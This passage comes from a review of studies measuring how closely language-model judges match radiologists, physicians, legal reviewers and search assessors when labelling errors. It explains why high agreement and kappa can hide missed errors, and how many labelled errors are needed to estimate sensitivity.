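The comparison also calls for caution because the 95% confidence intervals overlap, at 0.40 to 0.50 for RadMatch and 0.31 to 0.49 for the radiologists. In addition, if one radiologist is strict about what counts as significant and the other is lenient, a judge that falls between them will agree with each better than they agree with each other.

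The result for all CT errors is more informative because the radiologists agree with each other at 0.69. RadMatch agrees with them at 0.53. Better agreement was clearly possible, since using only the number of errors Claude had inserted as the score would have reached 0.70. A single call to the same judge, without RadMatch's stages, reached 0.66. RadMatch falls further short of the agreement between radiologists for the abdomen (0.50 against 0.73) than for the chest (0.56 against 0.65). Even for invented findings, the most common type of error, RadMatch reaches 0.63, compared with 0.82 between radiologists.

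These results may also favour RadMatch because its makers built the test set. The radiologists labelled the drafts blind, so nobody could have steered individual labels towards RadMatch. But the makers chose the kinds of error to insert, and the radiologists' definition of a significant error is close to the one in RadMatch's prompts. CRIMSON, the closest competitor, may be at a disadvantage because its rules were written for chest X-rays. None of the drafts came from a CT report generator, so we can't tell from this set how well the method handles the mistakes that such generators make.

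### Finding errors and weighing them

RadMatch and radiologists can agree on the number of errors but count different ones. Corbière and colleagues therefore had three radiologists review RadMatch's decisions on 60 studies, made up of 48 CT scans and 12 chest X-rays. The draft reports came from 13 generators, plus some templates describing a normal scan. Each radiologist took 20 studies, read the two reports alongside RadMatch's decisions, and confirmed or corrected each decision. The review covered 1,091 items in total.

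They confirmed 98.5% of the matches between findings and 93.6% of the errors that RadMatch had counted. When it had found no error, they agreed 99.4% of the time. Their opinion of its severity ratings was much lower. RadMatch had called 100 errors clinically significant, and the radiologists changed a quarter of them:

| Radiologists' decision | Errors RadMatch had called significant |
|---|---|
| Significant | 75 |
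| An error, but insignificant | 21 |
| Not an error | 4 |

So 96 of the 100 were errors of some kind. The radiologists also upgraded 10 errors that RadMatch had called insignificant and added 3 significant ones that it had not recorded. They therefore counted 88 significant errors, and RadMatch had labelled 75 of them as significant, a sensitivity of 85%. It did worst on the abdomen, where the radiologists agreed with only 43 of its 61 significant labels.

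The design of the audit probably makes RadMatch look more accurate than it is. The radiologists saw RadMatch's decision before making their own, and people tend to accept a plausible answer they are shown. They may also have overlooked errors that RadMatch had missed, and because only one radiologist reviewed each study, nobody else would have caught these oversights. Corbière and colleagues say that the figures measure how often radiologists accept a decision on review, which is an easier test than agreeing with someone who read the reports unaided. But this bias makes the result on severity more convincing, because the radiologists overturned a quarter of the "significant" labels even though the set-up encouraged them to agree.

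Other tests also show lower agreement on significant errors. On RadPref, RadMatch's agreement with radiologists is 0.78 for all errors and 0.63 for significant ones. On RadEvalX, Jev's drops from 0.573 to 0.346, which is unsurprising because its basic version has no question about severity. Baharoon and colleagues compared how CRIMSON and a radiologist rated the errors that both had found, using CRIMSON's severity scale. The levels matched in 75% to 82% of cases, depending on the radiologist, and most disagreements were by one level.

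Judges, then, are better at finding differences between two reports than at deciding how much they matter. The same is true of radiologists, whose agreement drops from 0.89 to 0.77 on RadPref and from 0.69 to 0.40 on CT when they count only significant errors. Finding a difference mostly requires careful reading, but deciding how much it matters requires a view on what a doctor would do next, and doctors differ on that. A hospital that needs labels for serious errors should probably use the judge to find the errors and have its own clinicians check the severity ratings.

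Judges also find some types of error more reliably than others. Bologna and colleagues compared judges' and radiologists' counts of each type of error in RadEvalExpert's findings sections. Agreement ranged from 0.52 to 0.59 for false and missing findings, and from 0.26 to 0.47 for rarer types, such as a wrong location or severity. Most judges also counted too many errors in drafts where radiologists had found fewer than six, and too few in drafts where radiologists had found more.

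### Would a stronger judge help?

Corbière and colleagues ran RadMatch with eight models as the judge. Six were nearly tied on chest X-rays: the open models Qwen3.8 27B and Gemma 4 31B, and the proprietary models GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

| Test set | Range for the six judges | Radiologists with each other |
|---|---|---|
| ReXVal, all errors | 0.79–0.82 | 0.81 |
| RadEvalExpert, significant errors | 0.51–0.53 | not reported |
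| RadPref, significant errors | 0.61–0.64 | 0.77 |

A seventh model, the lighter Qwen3.5 35B-A3B, scored slightly lower on ReXVal, at 0.75. On significant CT errors, all seven scored between 0.40 and 0.48. Only MedGemma 1.5 4B did badly, with 0.38 on RadEvalExpert and 0.17 on CT. A judge must be able to follow the instructions, but beyond that, a bigger or newer model made little difference.

Bologna and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with GREEN's prompt on RaTE-Eval. GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.42, while the newer and larger GPT-5 scored 0.33 on its low reasoning setting. Longer reasoning didn't reliably raise scores and sometimes lowered them. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.45 on the low setting but 0.20 on the high one.

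One possible explanation is that the tests can no longer measure differences between good judges. This is plausible for ReXVal, where the judges already agree with radiologists as well as radiologists agree with each other. Noise in the labels could hide any improvement beyond that.

RadPref is harder to explain this way. Radiologists agree with each other there at 0.77, so the models have room to improve, but six models from four companies score between 0.61 and 0.64. They were all given RadMatch's instructions, including its rules about which findings are significant. The most likely cause is that those rules differ from how the three radiologists weigh errors. If so, a more capable model would follow the rules more closely but still disagree with the radiologists.

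At least for comparing one short report with another, changing the instructions or adding local examples therefore seems more promising than waiting for a stronger judge. When Bologna and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 mini descriptions of the error types and ten examples scored by radiologists, its agreement on RadEvalExpert's findings sections rose from 0.36 to 0.45. Training on labelled examples can raise agreement more, but the gain may not carry over to other data. Their trained version of Qwen3 30B got 0.58 on RaTE-Eval, the best result of any judge they tried there, but only 0.19 on RadEvalExpert.

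If the models are nearly tied, a hospital can choose between them on practical grounds. An open model can run inside the hospital, so patient reports never leave it, and its weights stay the same until someone changes them. This stability is useful because judges that rank drafts equally well still count different numbers of errors. On ReXVal, GPT-4.1 found an average of 1.62 errors per draft and GPT-5.2 found 1.40. With a rule such as "send back any report with two errors", changing the judge would change which reports are sent back.

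Random sampling also affects how closely the labels match those of radiologists. Huang and colleagues ran RadMatch five times on the same 50 drafts. Only 10% of the drafts got the same score every time with random sampling on, compared with 82% with it off. Turning sampling off also raised the average agreement with radiologists from 0.40 to 0.47, a bigger change than any difference among the six leading judges on chest X-rays.

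### Scoring without a reference

Schwartz and colleagues' method, RadRef, scores a draft report without using the radiologist's report. For each of 69 possible findings, a model that can read images answers whether the X-ray shows the finding and, separately, whether the chest is free of it. Asking both questions guards against a model's tendency to answer yes. A second image model writes five free-text descriptions of the X-ray, and findings that recur across them get more weight. A language model then lists the findings that the draft reports as present or absent, and the draft gains or loses points depending on whether these claims fit the image. Findings related to the reason for the scan count for more.

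Schwartz and colleagues compared RadRef with existing methods on pairs of ReXVal drafts for the same X-ray. The table shows how often each method gave the better score to the draft with fewer errors, excluding pairs with tied scores.

| Method | Uses the radiologist's report | False and missing findings together | Missing findings only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRIMSON | yes | 76.9% | 68.7% |
| GREEN | yes | 73.9% | 68.5% |
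| RadRef | no | 73.1% | 70.2% |
| RadFact | yes | 72.6% | 55.8% |

RadRef has no access to the reference, yet it comes surprisingly close to three methods that do, though leaving out ties helps it. It gave equal scores to 38% of the pairs, and if each tie counts as half right, its overall figure falls to 64.3%. CRIMSON is then 8.3 points ahead, but with only 50 X-rays, the uncertainty is too large to rule out that the two perform equally well. RadMatch was not in the comparison.

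The older methods choose the worse of two drafts for the same X-ray about a quarter of the time, even when they can compare both with the radiologist's report.

The choice of model matters far more in RadRef than in RadMatch. RadRef was right 73.1% of the time with MedGemma 27B reading the X-rays, 68.6% with Lingshu 32B, and 43.3% with the small MedGemma 4B, which is worse than guessing. Reading an X-ray is still hard for these models, while comparing two short texts is not, so better models could improve checks like RadRef even if they add little to checks like RadMatch. RadRef can also catch a finding that is visible on the X-ray but missing from both the draft and the radiologist's report, which no comparison with a reference can do.

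## How closely do they match human labels on clinical notes, legal answers and search results?

Radiology judges all do roughly the same task, comparing two short reports and listing the differences. Tasks in other fields vary much more, from checking whether a discharge summary mentions a particular diagnosis to marking a law exam. In these fields, the judges' agreement with humans ranges from about chance to slightly better than a single physician's. The studies also use different statistics, so a kappa from one can't be compared directly with a percentage from another. As in radiology, the benchmark is how well the humans in the same study agreed with each other.

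### Is this fact in the summary?

*MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2026) tested language models as judges on a task that leaves little room for interpretation. Physicians read the discharge summaries of 30 Stanford hospital patients and picked three key facts from each, such as a new diagnosis or an essential follow-up visit. Two AI systems then wrote summaries of the same 30 stays. For each key fact, a "jury" of ten language models voted on whether the AI summary included it, and seven physicians independently answered the same question.

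The jury's kappa against the physicians' majority vote was 0.81 on one system's summaries and 0.75 on the other's. The researchers also compared each physician with the majority of the other six. The physicians' average kappa was well below the jury's on the first system's summaries, at 0.67, but only 0.02 below it on the second's. The 95% confidence interval for that 0.02 difference runs from −0.11 to 0.15, so the jury could be somewhat better or somewhat worse than a physician on the second system's summaries.

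The jury did well partly because it pools ten votes. Each model alone agreed with the physicians much less than the jury did, and the jury was compared with a single doctor.

The task also tests only for missing facts, so a summary that includes all three key facts and an invented stroke would get full marks for fact presence. The jury did look for statements that contradicted the key facts, and it reported contradiction rates of 10% to 25%, depending on the system. One summary, for example, described a switch from one blood thinner to another as a first prescription. But the seven physicians labelled only fact presence, so the study doesn't measure how often the jury agrees with them about contradictions.

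### Does the patient's record support the claim?

*VeriFact* tests a harder version of the task, because the judge, Llama 3.1 70B, is not given a list of facts to look for. The claims come from two accounts of each of 100 patients' hospital stays, one written by a clinician and one by a language model. Three clinicians from a group of 25 labelled each claim. Their majority vote set the reference label, and extra physicians settled 478 disputed claims.

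| Model-written text | *VeriFact* with the consensus | Clinicians with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sentences | 92.7% | 84.7% |
| Single claims | 88.8% | 88.5% |

The developers conclude that the system checks facts better than the average clinician, but the table compares the judge's agreement with the consensus to clinicians' agreement with each other. As with the radiologists' CT counts, people who make independent mistakes agree less with each other than with the right answer. If each clinician matched the consensus on 92% of sentences, two clinicians would agree on only about 85%, close to the table's figure. This suggests that the judge is about as reliable as one clinician on whole sentences. On single claims, the judge matches the consensus less often than the roughly 94% expected of a typical clinician.

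Agreement was lower on the accounts written by clinicians. The clinicians agreed with each other on 73.3% of single claims and 66.6% of sentences. These accounts were harder to label because the original authors had learned things from notes on other wards or bedside conversations that were not in the available records. Many true statements therefore had no support in the records. The judge tended to label them Not Supported where the human labellers chose Not Addressed. Merging those two labels raised the judge's agreement with the consensus by 10 to 15 points, to about 79%.

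### Is the text safe to use?

*Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (Collaco, Wood and colleagues, 2026) also reports a high kappa. The study collected 1,285 exchanges between 112 surgery patients and a chatbot at the Mayo Clinic. Two physicians from a group of three labelled each exchange, first for whether the question was within the chatbot's scope and then for whether the chatbot had handled it properly. They settled disagreements by discussion. The LLM judge followed the same two steps, using approved clinical guidance. It chose the same label as the physicians, out of four possible labels, in 93.1% of exchanges, for a kappa of 0.852.

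The physicians labelled 357 of the responses incorrect. The judge caught 322 of these, a sensitivity of 90%, and wrongly flagged 50 of the 928 correct ones, a false alarm rate of 5%. In half of the 50 false alarms, it flagged the answer as too vague or incomplete. The study's "incorrect" label covers incomplete answers and needless referrals to the emergency services as well as false statements, so the share of false statements the judge would catch could differ from 90%.

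Preparation probably helped the judge match human labels. Two physicians wrote 132 practice questions, compared their own labels with the judge's, and revised the instructions until they had rules for the unclear cases. They froze the instructions before the real test. Both the chatbot and the judge used Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is a weakness because the judge may share some of the chatbot's mistakes.

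In *Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models* (Aali, Bikia and colleagues, 2025), 12 physicians graded the risk in 840 model-written texts from 1 (no risk) to 4 (an expert must rewrite the text). The texts included answers about medication, summaries of consultations, and hospital notes translated into Spanish. The language-model judge compared each text with the generator's input, without a reference. Because the researchers had told the generator to insert errors of varying severity, serious errors were far more common than in ordinary output.

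GPT-4o was poor at picking the exact grade, with an average F1 of 0.545 across the four grades. It did much better when the researchers merged the grades into "safe" and "unsafe", catching 84% of the unsafe texts with a false alarm rate of 14%. For comparison, the physicians' agreement on safe or unsafe was 0.754 by Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, as kappa does, and works with any number of labellers.

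The researchers then trained several judges on artificial errors, a method they call MedVAL. The training helped small models most. GPT-4o's F1 for classifying texts as safe or unsafe fell slightly, from 0.858 to 0.849. Its false alarm rate fell from 14% to 9%, but the share of unsafe texts it missed rose from 17% to 21%, which matters if the judge is used as a safety check.

Judges generally did better on tasks where the physicians agreed more. The correlation between the physicians' alpha and the trained GPT-4o's F1 was 0.67, but this is based on only six tasks. The Spanish translations were an exception, since the physicians agreed almost perfectly on them (0.943) but the trained GPT-4o's F1 on the four grades was only 0.483.

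### How good is the note?

Two studies asked judges to rate the overall quality of clinical documents and got opposite results. *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (Croxford and colleagues, 2025) used the PDSQI-9, a questionnaire that rates summaries of patient records on nine qualities, including accuracy, thoroughness and organisation. It measured agreement by the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between summaries rather than between raters. Genovese and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3-mini reached 0.818 with the clinicians (95% confidence interval 0.772 to 0.854), and that the median difference between its scores and theirs was zero.

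The judge's design affected its reliability in ways that would be hard to predict. Worked examples made GPT-4o and some other models less reliable. One model reasoning step by step did better than a panel of models, although Grolleau and colleagues found that a panel did much better than its individual members.

Burn, Zwick and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes*, found much lower agreement between a model and physicians at a Swiss hospital. Nine physicians rated 150 German discharge notes on nine qualities, and Qwen 2.5 72B rated them on the same scale. The researchers then measured how often two raters preferred the same one of two note generators. Pairs of physicians agreed 62% to 74% of the time. Qwen agreed with individual physicians only 46% to 58% of the time, and random choices would give 50%.

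The notes were hard to tell apart in quality. The five generator set-ups had median scores between 28 and 33 on a scale from 9 to 45, and agreement among the physicians was low (alpha = 0.326). Small differences in taste could therefore decide many of the comparisons. Still, the physicians agreed somewhat on which notes were better, and the judge's assessments mostly didn't reflect that agreement.

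Both studies used nine-part quality scales, so the scale alone can't explain the gap, but they differed in language, judge model and statistic. A judge can get a high intraclass correlation by separating very good summaries from very bad ones, and still be useless for choosing between two notes of similar quality. Burn and colleagues tested only one judge, an older open model, so a stronger one might have done better on the same notes.

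### Criteria instead of a reference

HealthBench, a test that OpenAI published in 2025, grades answers to health questions against criteria written by physicians rather than against a reference report. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which introduces a similar test in Chinese, reports that HealthBench involved 262 physicians and has 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations. Each criterion carries positive or negative points, and the grader marks it as met or not met (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025). In an invented example, an answer would gain 8 points for advising a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance and lose 9 for recommending aspirin to someone who has mentioned an allergy to it.

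OpenAI checked its grader, GPT-4.1, against 60,896 physician grades on 34 criteria that apply to many conversations. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 on balanced F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the check and got nearly the same score, 0.707.

The physicians often disagreed with each other too. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports an overall disagreement rate of 22.5%, ranging from 19.2% for criteria about expressing uncertainty to 30.0% for criteria about asking the user for missing information.

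*JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version, tested its graders on 52 of the original cases. They scored between 0.667 and 0.674 against the physicians, who scored 0.728 against each other. On the Japanese material, two physicians agreed on 75.6% of criteria, with a kappa of 0.512. Written criteria don't guarantee agreement even among doctors, probably partly because many criteria need interpretation. For example, whether an answer "asks for enough context" is more debatable than whether a summary mentions a blood clot.

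### With and without a reference answer

*Automating evaluation of LLM-generated responses to patient questions about rare diseases* (Zhao, Oh and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of whether a reference helps judges. Seven models answered 25 questions about a group of rare lymphatic diseases, and three specialists scored the answers for accuracy from 1 to 5. The specialists rated GPT-4's answers highest, so these became the reference. Six judges then scored the other 150 answers with and without the reference.

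Removing the reference hurt the weaker judges most. DeepSeek-R1 14B's rank correlation with the specialists fell from 0.506 to 0.183, and LLaMA 3.3 70B's fell from 0.596 to 0.409. GPT-4's fell by less than 0.1 from 0.758, while Qwen3 32B did about equally well with or without the reference. Strong models have probably already learned much of what the reference contains. Aali and colleagues' results on medication texts are consistent with this. The trained GPT-4o graded those answers better than it graded the other tasks, even though the input was just a question, with no source to check against.

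Agreement was weaker when Zhao and colleagues reduced the scores to "accurate" and "inaccurate", with a best correlation of about 0.51. This two-way split is the more relevant test for labelling errors. GPT-4 gave high marks to some well-organised answers despite clinically important mistakes, such as a wrong statement about how a disease is inherited.

*Demo* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) reports the lowest agreement in this group, an average kappa of 0.118. Three models labelled medical chatbot answers for whether they advised managing symptoms at home, seeing a doctor, or getting tests or specialist care. The kappa measures how well the models agreed with each other, since the study had no human labels or reference. The models were small, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, and one labelled nearly every answer as advising both home care and a doctor's visit. The other two agreed moderately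 on home care, with a kappa of 0.480. The low average is a good reason not to rely on a single small judge, but it doesn't measure how well a strong judge matches physicians.

### Do search citations support the answer?

AI search engines cite web pages for their statements, and checking whether a page supports a statement is similar to checking a claim against a reference. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, using answers from 45 systems on 36 topics at TREC, a yearly evaluation of search systems. They paired each sentence with the first passage it cited. Trained human assessors and GPT-4o then judged whether the passage gave the sentence full, partial or no support.

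When the assessors worked from scratch, GPT-4o chose the same label as they did for 56% of 6,742 pairs. Given how often each used the three labels, chance would produce about 34% agreement, so kappa is about 0.33. GPT-4o was also more lenient. The assessors labelled 35% of pairs "no support", while GPT-4o gave that label to 18%. It agreed with the assessors on 40% of the pairs they had labelled "no support".

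The disagreement seems to reflect problems with the human labels as well as GPT-4o's. Another person relabelled 537 of the disputed pairs. Among those from the from-scratch group, the new labels matched GPT-4o's 51% of the time and the original assessors' 31% of the time. The assessors had sometimes overlooked supporting text in the middle of a passage. GPT-4o sometimes ignored the end of a sentence, or chose "partial support" because the passage was on the same theme. One person's labels aren't enough to show who was right overall, particularly as this person was more lenient than both GPT-4o and the assessors, and found full support in half of the disputed pairs.

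A second model was not an independent check. On the disputed from-scratch pairs, Llama 3.1 405B agreed with GPT-4o at a kappa of 0.60 and with the human assessors at −0.20. Both models may have been right, but they may also have shared a tendency to choose "partial support", which both did for about half of these pairs.

On 14 other topics, the assessors saw GPT-4o's label before giving their own, and agreement rose to 72%. Some of the rise may be due to the different topics, and some to seeing the label first, which may also have raised agreement in the radiologists' audit of RadMatch.

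These disagreements had much less effect on the ranking of the 45 systems. Kendall's tau between the human and GPT-4o rankings was above 0.79, because mistakes on single sentences partly cancel out when averaged over a whole system. This averaging doesn't help someone who needs to know whether a particular sentence is supported.

### Marking German law exams

In *BenGER*, Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini, acting as the judge, an exam case, an expert's reference solution and an answer to mark. It awarded up to 100 points across ten criteria, including the correct result, the legal basis and the writing. To check the judge's marking, the researchers chose 45 answers, 15 each from people working alone, people using AI, and models. Three reviewers marked each answer without knowing who had written it.

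The judge's marks on legal answers had a correlation of 0.76 with the reviewers' average, and its kappa for pass or fail was 0.60. Its marks were typically 10.8 points from the average, which is within the usual range of human disagreement. The highest and lowest of the three human marks were 23.9 points apart on average, so two reviewers typically differed by about 16 points.

The researchers also tested whether the judge could replace a reviewer. For each reviewer, they checked whether the judge agreed with the other reviewers at least as closely as that reviewer did. A judge passes if it matches or beats at least half of the reviewers in this way. GPT-5.4-mini passed on human-written answers, where it matched or beat three of the five reviewers. On model-written answers it matched or beat none, and the five other judges tested also did worse on model-written answers than on human-written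 ones.

That result is worrying because judges mostly label model-written text, but the evidence is weak. Each reviewer had marked only 7 to 21 answers, fewer than the 50 to 100 that the test's designers recommend. The test counts a success only when the result is statistically clear, so success is harder with just 15 model-written answers. The correlation with the reviewers also fell, to 0.64, but with 15 answers the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.87. Even the pass on human-written answers is uncertain, because the 95% interval for the share of reviewers matched is 0.15 to 0.95.

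### Which differences matter?

The table compares the tasks on features that might explain the results. "Listed" means someone wrote down in advance which facts or criteria the judge should look for.

| Task | What the judge decides | Listed | Text by | Judge with humans | Humans with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key facts in summaries | present or absent | yes | model | kappa 0.75–0.81 | kappa 0.67–0.73 |
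| Claims in hospital accounts | supported, not supported or not addressed | no | model | 89–93% | 85–89% |
| Same, two labels for the judge | supported or not | no | human | 79% | 67–73% (three labels) |
| Surgery patients' questions | in scope, and handled properly | no | model | kappa 0.85 | – |
| Risk in medical texts | safe or unsafe | no | model | F1 0.86 | alpha 0.75 |
| Summaries of records | nine quality ratings | no | model | intraclass correlation 0.82 | – |
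| Discharge notes | nine quality ratings | no | model | 46–58% | 62–74% |
| HealthBench, 52 cases | criterion met or not | yes | model | F1 0.67 | F1 0.73 |
| Search citations | full, partial or no support | no | model | 56% | – |
| Law exams | marks on ten criteria | no | human / model | correlation 0.76 / 0.64 | – |

Models tend to match human labels more closely on narrow questions than on open ones. This difference has the best evidence because some studies asked the same models both kinds of question about the same texts. Genovese and colleagues describe a study in which five open models labelled 1,080 answers to patients' questions. On average, the models matched the experts on 98% of answers when asked whether the answer fitted the scientific consensus, 68% when asked about missing content, and 49% when asked about empathy. Most of the answers were sound, which makes high agreement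 on the first question easier to reach. In another study, Llama 2 70B checked 40 clinical notes for internal contradictions. Its kappa with human reviewers was 1.00 for the patient's gender, 0.79 for age and 0.32 for body parts. The law judge also agreed best with reviewers on the structured criteria and worst on presentation and form.

Clear boundaries between the labels probably matter as much as a narrow question. Whether a passage supports a sentence is a very narrow question, yet GPT-4o matched the assessors on only 56% of pairs. Many of the disagreements involved "partial support", a label that people can reasonably apply in different ways.

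Listing the facts in advance plausibly helps, but nobody has tested this separately by giving the same judge the same summaries with and without the list. Grolleau and colleagues' jury had a list and did very well, but HealthBench's graders also have one and do only moderately well. A judge working from a list will also usually miss false statements that nobody anticipated.

These studies also can't show that judging whether something is present is easier than judging how good it is. Questions about presence are nearly always narrow and questions about quality are nearly always open, so either difference could explain the results. The two studies of clinical quality ratings contradict each other, and this may be as much because the judges differed in strength as because the questions differed.

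Whether a human or a model wrote the text clearly made a difference in *VeriFact*, where the judge did better on model-written text. It may also have made a difference in the law exams, where the judge did better on human-written text. In both cases, agreement may have fallen because the text went beyond what the reference covered. The clinicians' accounts contained information that was missing from the records, and Nagl and colleagues found that their judge diverged from reviewers when an answer reached its result by a different route from the reference solution. No study has tested this explanation directly. If it is right, the riskiest labels are those on correct statements that the reference's author had no reason to include, whether a human or a model wrote the text being checked.

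## Why can high agreement hide missed errors?

Most claims in a generated text are correct, so a judge can agree with an expert about nearly all of them and still miss many of the errors. Bedi and colleagues checked GPT-5's labels on medical summaries against two clinicians, and the full counts they published show this clearly.

The clinicians worked independently on a random sample of 46 documents from three datasets: 15 visit notes drawn from doctor–patient conversations (ACI-Bench), 16 summaries of hospital stays (MIMIC-BHC) and 15 summaries of chest X-ray findings (MIMIC-CXR). Like GPT-5, they marked each summary sentence as supported by the source text or not. F1 measures performance on one label at a time, and here the score depends heavily on which label is used.

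| | Sentences | "Supported": GPT-5 with clinicians | "Supported": clinicians with each other | "Unsupported": GPT-5 with clinicians | "Unsupported": clinicians with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit notes | 465 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Hospital stays | 228 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Chest X-rays | 79 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.31 | 0.80 |

About 95% of the sentences were supported, and as Bedi and colleagues point out, the scores for "supported" mainly reflect agreement about those sentences. On their own, these scores could give the misleading impression that GPT-5 labels almost as well as a clinician.

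### The four counts

These are the counts for the visit notes, with the first clinician:

| | Clinician: unsupported | Clinician: supported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5: unsupported** | 16 | 6 | 22 |
| **GPT-5: supported** | 16 | 427 | 443 |
| **Total** | 32 | 433 | 465 |

GPT-5 and the clinician agreed on 443 of the 465 sentences (95%), with a kappa of 0.57. If we treat the clinician's labels as correct, GPT-5 had a false alarm rate of 1.4% but found only 16 of the 32 errors, a sensitivity of 50%.

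With this clinician, GPT-5's F1 is 0.97 for "supported" and 0.59 for "unsupported", although both scores come from the same 22 disagreements. Those disagreements weigh little against 427 shared "supported" labels but heavily against 16 shared "unsupported" ones. (The 0.56 in the first table is the average for the two clinicians.)

A program that labelled every sentence as supported would have found no errors, yet it would have agreed with the clinician 93% of the time, with an F1 of 0.96 for "supported". GPT-5 did barely better on these two measures.

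A kappa of 0 would expose that program. But kappa does not distinguish missed errors from false alarms. If GPT-5 had missed 6 errors and raised 16 false alarms, kappa would still be 0.57, even though GPT-5 would have found 16 of 22 errors, or 73%.

Bedi and colleagues also checked whether GPT-5 did well only because most sentences were easy to label. They resampled the sentences so that a second model's scores were not clear-cut for half of them, and F1 fell only slightly, to between 0.94 and 0.96. These scores are again for the "supported" label, so they are weak evidence of how often GPT-5 misses errors.

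### How prevalence changes the figures

The agreement between a judge and an expert depends on three quantities:

$$\text{agreement} = \text{prevalence} \times \text{sensitivity} + (1 - \text{prevalence}) \times (1 - \text{false alarm rate})$$

In the visit notes, 6.9% of the sentences were errors, so missing half of them lowered GPT-5's agreement by only 3.4 points. The table shows what would happen if GPT-5's sensitivity and false alarm rate stayed the same but errors were rarer or more common.

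| Prevalence | Agreement | Kappa | Precision | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% | 0.34 | 27% | 50% |
| 6.9% (actual) | 95% | 0.57 | 73% | 50% |
| 20% | 89% | 0.58 | 90% | 50% |
| 50% | 74% | 0.49 | 97% | 50% |

Agreement is highest when errors are rare, so a generator that makes fewer errors makes the judge look more accurate, even if the judge still misses half of the errors.

Kappa also depends on how common each label is, as Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026) show in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*. Two vets examined the left eyes of 60 dogs to decide whether each dog was fit for breeding. They agreed on 53 eyes, but 52 of these were "yes", so kappa was only 0.18. When the researchers changed the data so that about half of the agreed cases were "no", but kept the seven disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77. Kappa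 can be negative when two raters agree on most items, according to *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*. Kowalska and colleagues suggest also reporting agreement for each label separately, using the same formula as F1. In the vets' original data, this agreement was 94% for "yes" and 22% for "no".

Two judges can therefore have similar kappas but miss very different shares of the errors. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) tested a panel of language models on 500 English translations from Pali, an ancient Indian language. The panel found 97.4% of the errors that the study's author had marked, but only 64.5% of its error labels were right. Those figures imply a kappa of about 0.59 and agreement of about 79%. GPT-5 had almost the same kappa on the visit notes and much higher agreement, yet it missed half of the errors, while the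 panel missed about 3%.

The panel's weakness was false alarms. It flagged about a third of the valid translations as errors. The sample was chosen to include many likely errors, and 38% of the translations turned out to have one. If only 5% had errors, and the panel's sensitivity and false alarm rate stayed the same, only about 13% of its error labels would be right. Precision measured on a sample with so many errors doesn't carry over to ordinary output.

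*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends averaging the sensitivity and the share of correct claims that the judge passes, because neither depends on how common errors are. GPT-5 would get 74% on the visit notes, and the program that never finds an error would get 50%. The average ranks judges better than raw agreement does, but it can still hide missed errors. A judge that found 74% of errors and wrongly flagged 26% of correct claims would also get 74%, so it makes more sense to report the two rates separately.

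### Other judges with the same problem

Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) found a more extreme case in *Beyond Consensus*, which includes a test on feedback about students' Python programs. Language models accepted more than 96% of valid outputs but caught fewer than 25% of invalid ones. If 5% of outputs were invalid, a judge with those rates would still label about 92% of all outputs correctly.

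Newer models can behave the same way. In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, Tang and Qu (2026) had Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna check a grammar test made up of 348 pairs of English sentences. In each pair, one sentence is meant to be acceptable and the other unacceptable. About 20 people had judged each pair, and in 19 pairs no more than half of them chose the sentence meant to be acceptable.

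| Who chose the better sentence | Agreement with the majority of other people | Share of the 19 doubtful pairs found |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 87% | 47% |
| Panel of five people | 93% | 44% |
| The three models, each alone | 94–95% | 9–20% |

The models nearly always chose the sentence the test's makers had intended. That was usually right, so the models agreed with the majority more often than the human panel did, but they found few of the doubtful pairs. When the models rated each sentence separately, they found 38–52% of the doubtful pairs, but their agreement with the majority fell to 81–90%.

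These percentages are rough because they come from only 19 doubtful pairs. In a larger test in Quebec French, with 112 doubtful pairs, the models found 38% to 46% of them and one person found 50%, a much smaller gap.

### How many errors do experts need to label?

GPT-5's sensitivity on the visit notes was measured on only 32 errors. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 34% to 66%, so GPT-5 might find anywhere from a third to two thirds of such errors. The 433 correct sentences don't narrow this range, because sensitivity depends only on the errors.

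The true uncertainty is probably larger because the 32 errors come from only 15 notes. Errors in the same note may share a cause, such as a confusing conversation, so they are not 32 independent tests. Kowalska and colleagues similarly warn against treating a dog's two eyes as independent.

For an expected sensitivity $S$ and a margin of $\pm L$, the number of errors needed for a 95% interval is

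$$n_{\text{errors}} = \frac{1.96^2 \times S(1-S)}{L^2}$$

With a sensitivity of 50% and a margin of 5 points, this comes to 385 errors. If 5% of claims are errors, experts must label about 7,700 claims to find that many (385 divided by 0.05). *A simple nomogram for sample size for estimating sensitivity and specificity* gives the same calculation for medical tests. *VeriFact* needed roughly seven minutes of clinician time per claim, and at that rate the labelling would take about 900 hours.

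Estimating sensitivity to within 10 points takes only 97 errors, or about 1,900 claims. It also takes fewer errors to measure a more sensitive judge. At 90% sensitivity, a margin of 5 points takes 139 errors, or about 2,800 claims. *An Elaboration on Sample Size Planning* (Bujang, 2023) advises against recruiting very large samples just to show that a test has a sensitivity of 70%, which seems sensible here too. The 32 errors in the visit notes are too few to show whether GPT-5 finds 40% or 60% of errors, but they are enough to rule out 90%, so a team that needed 90% could stop there.

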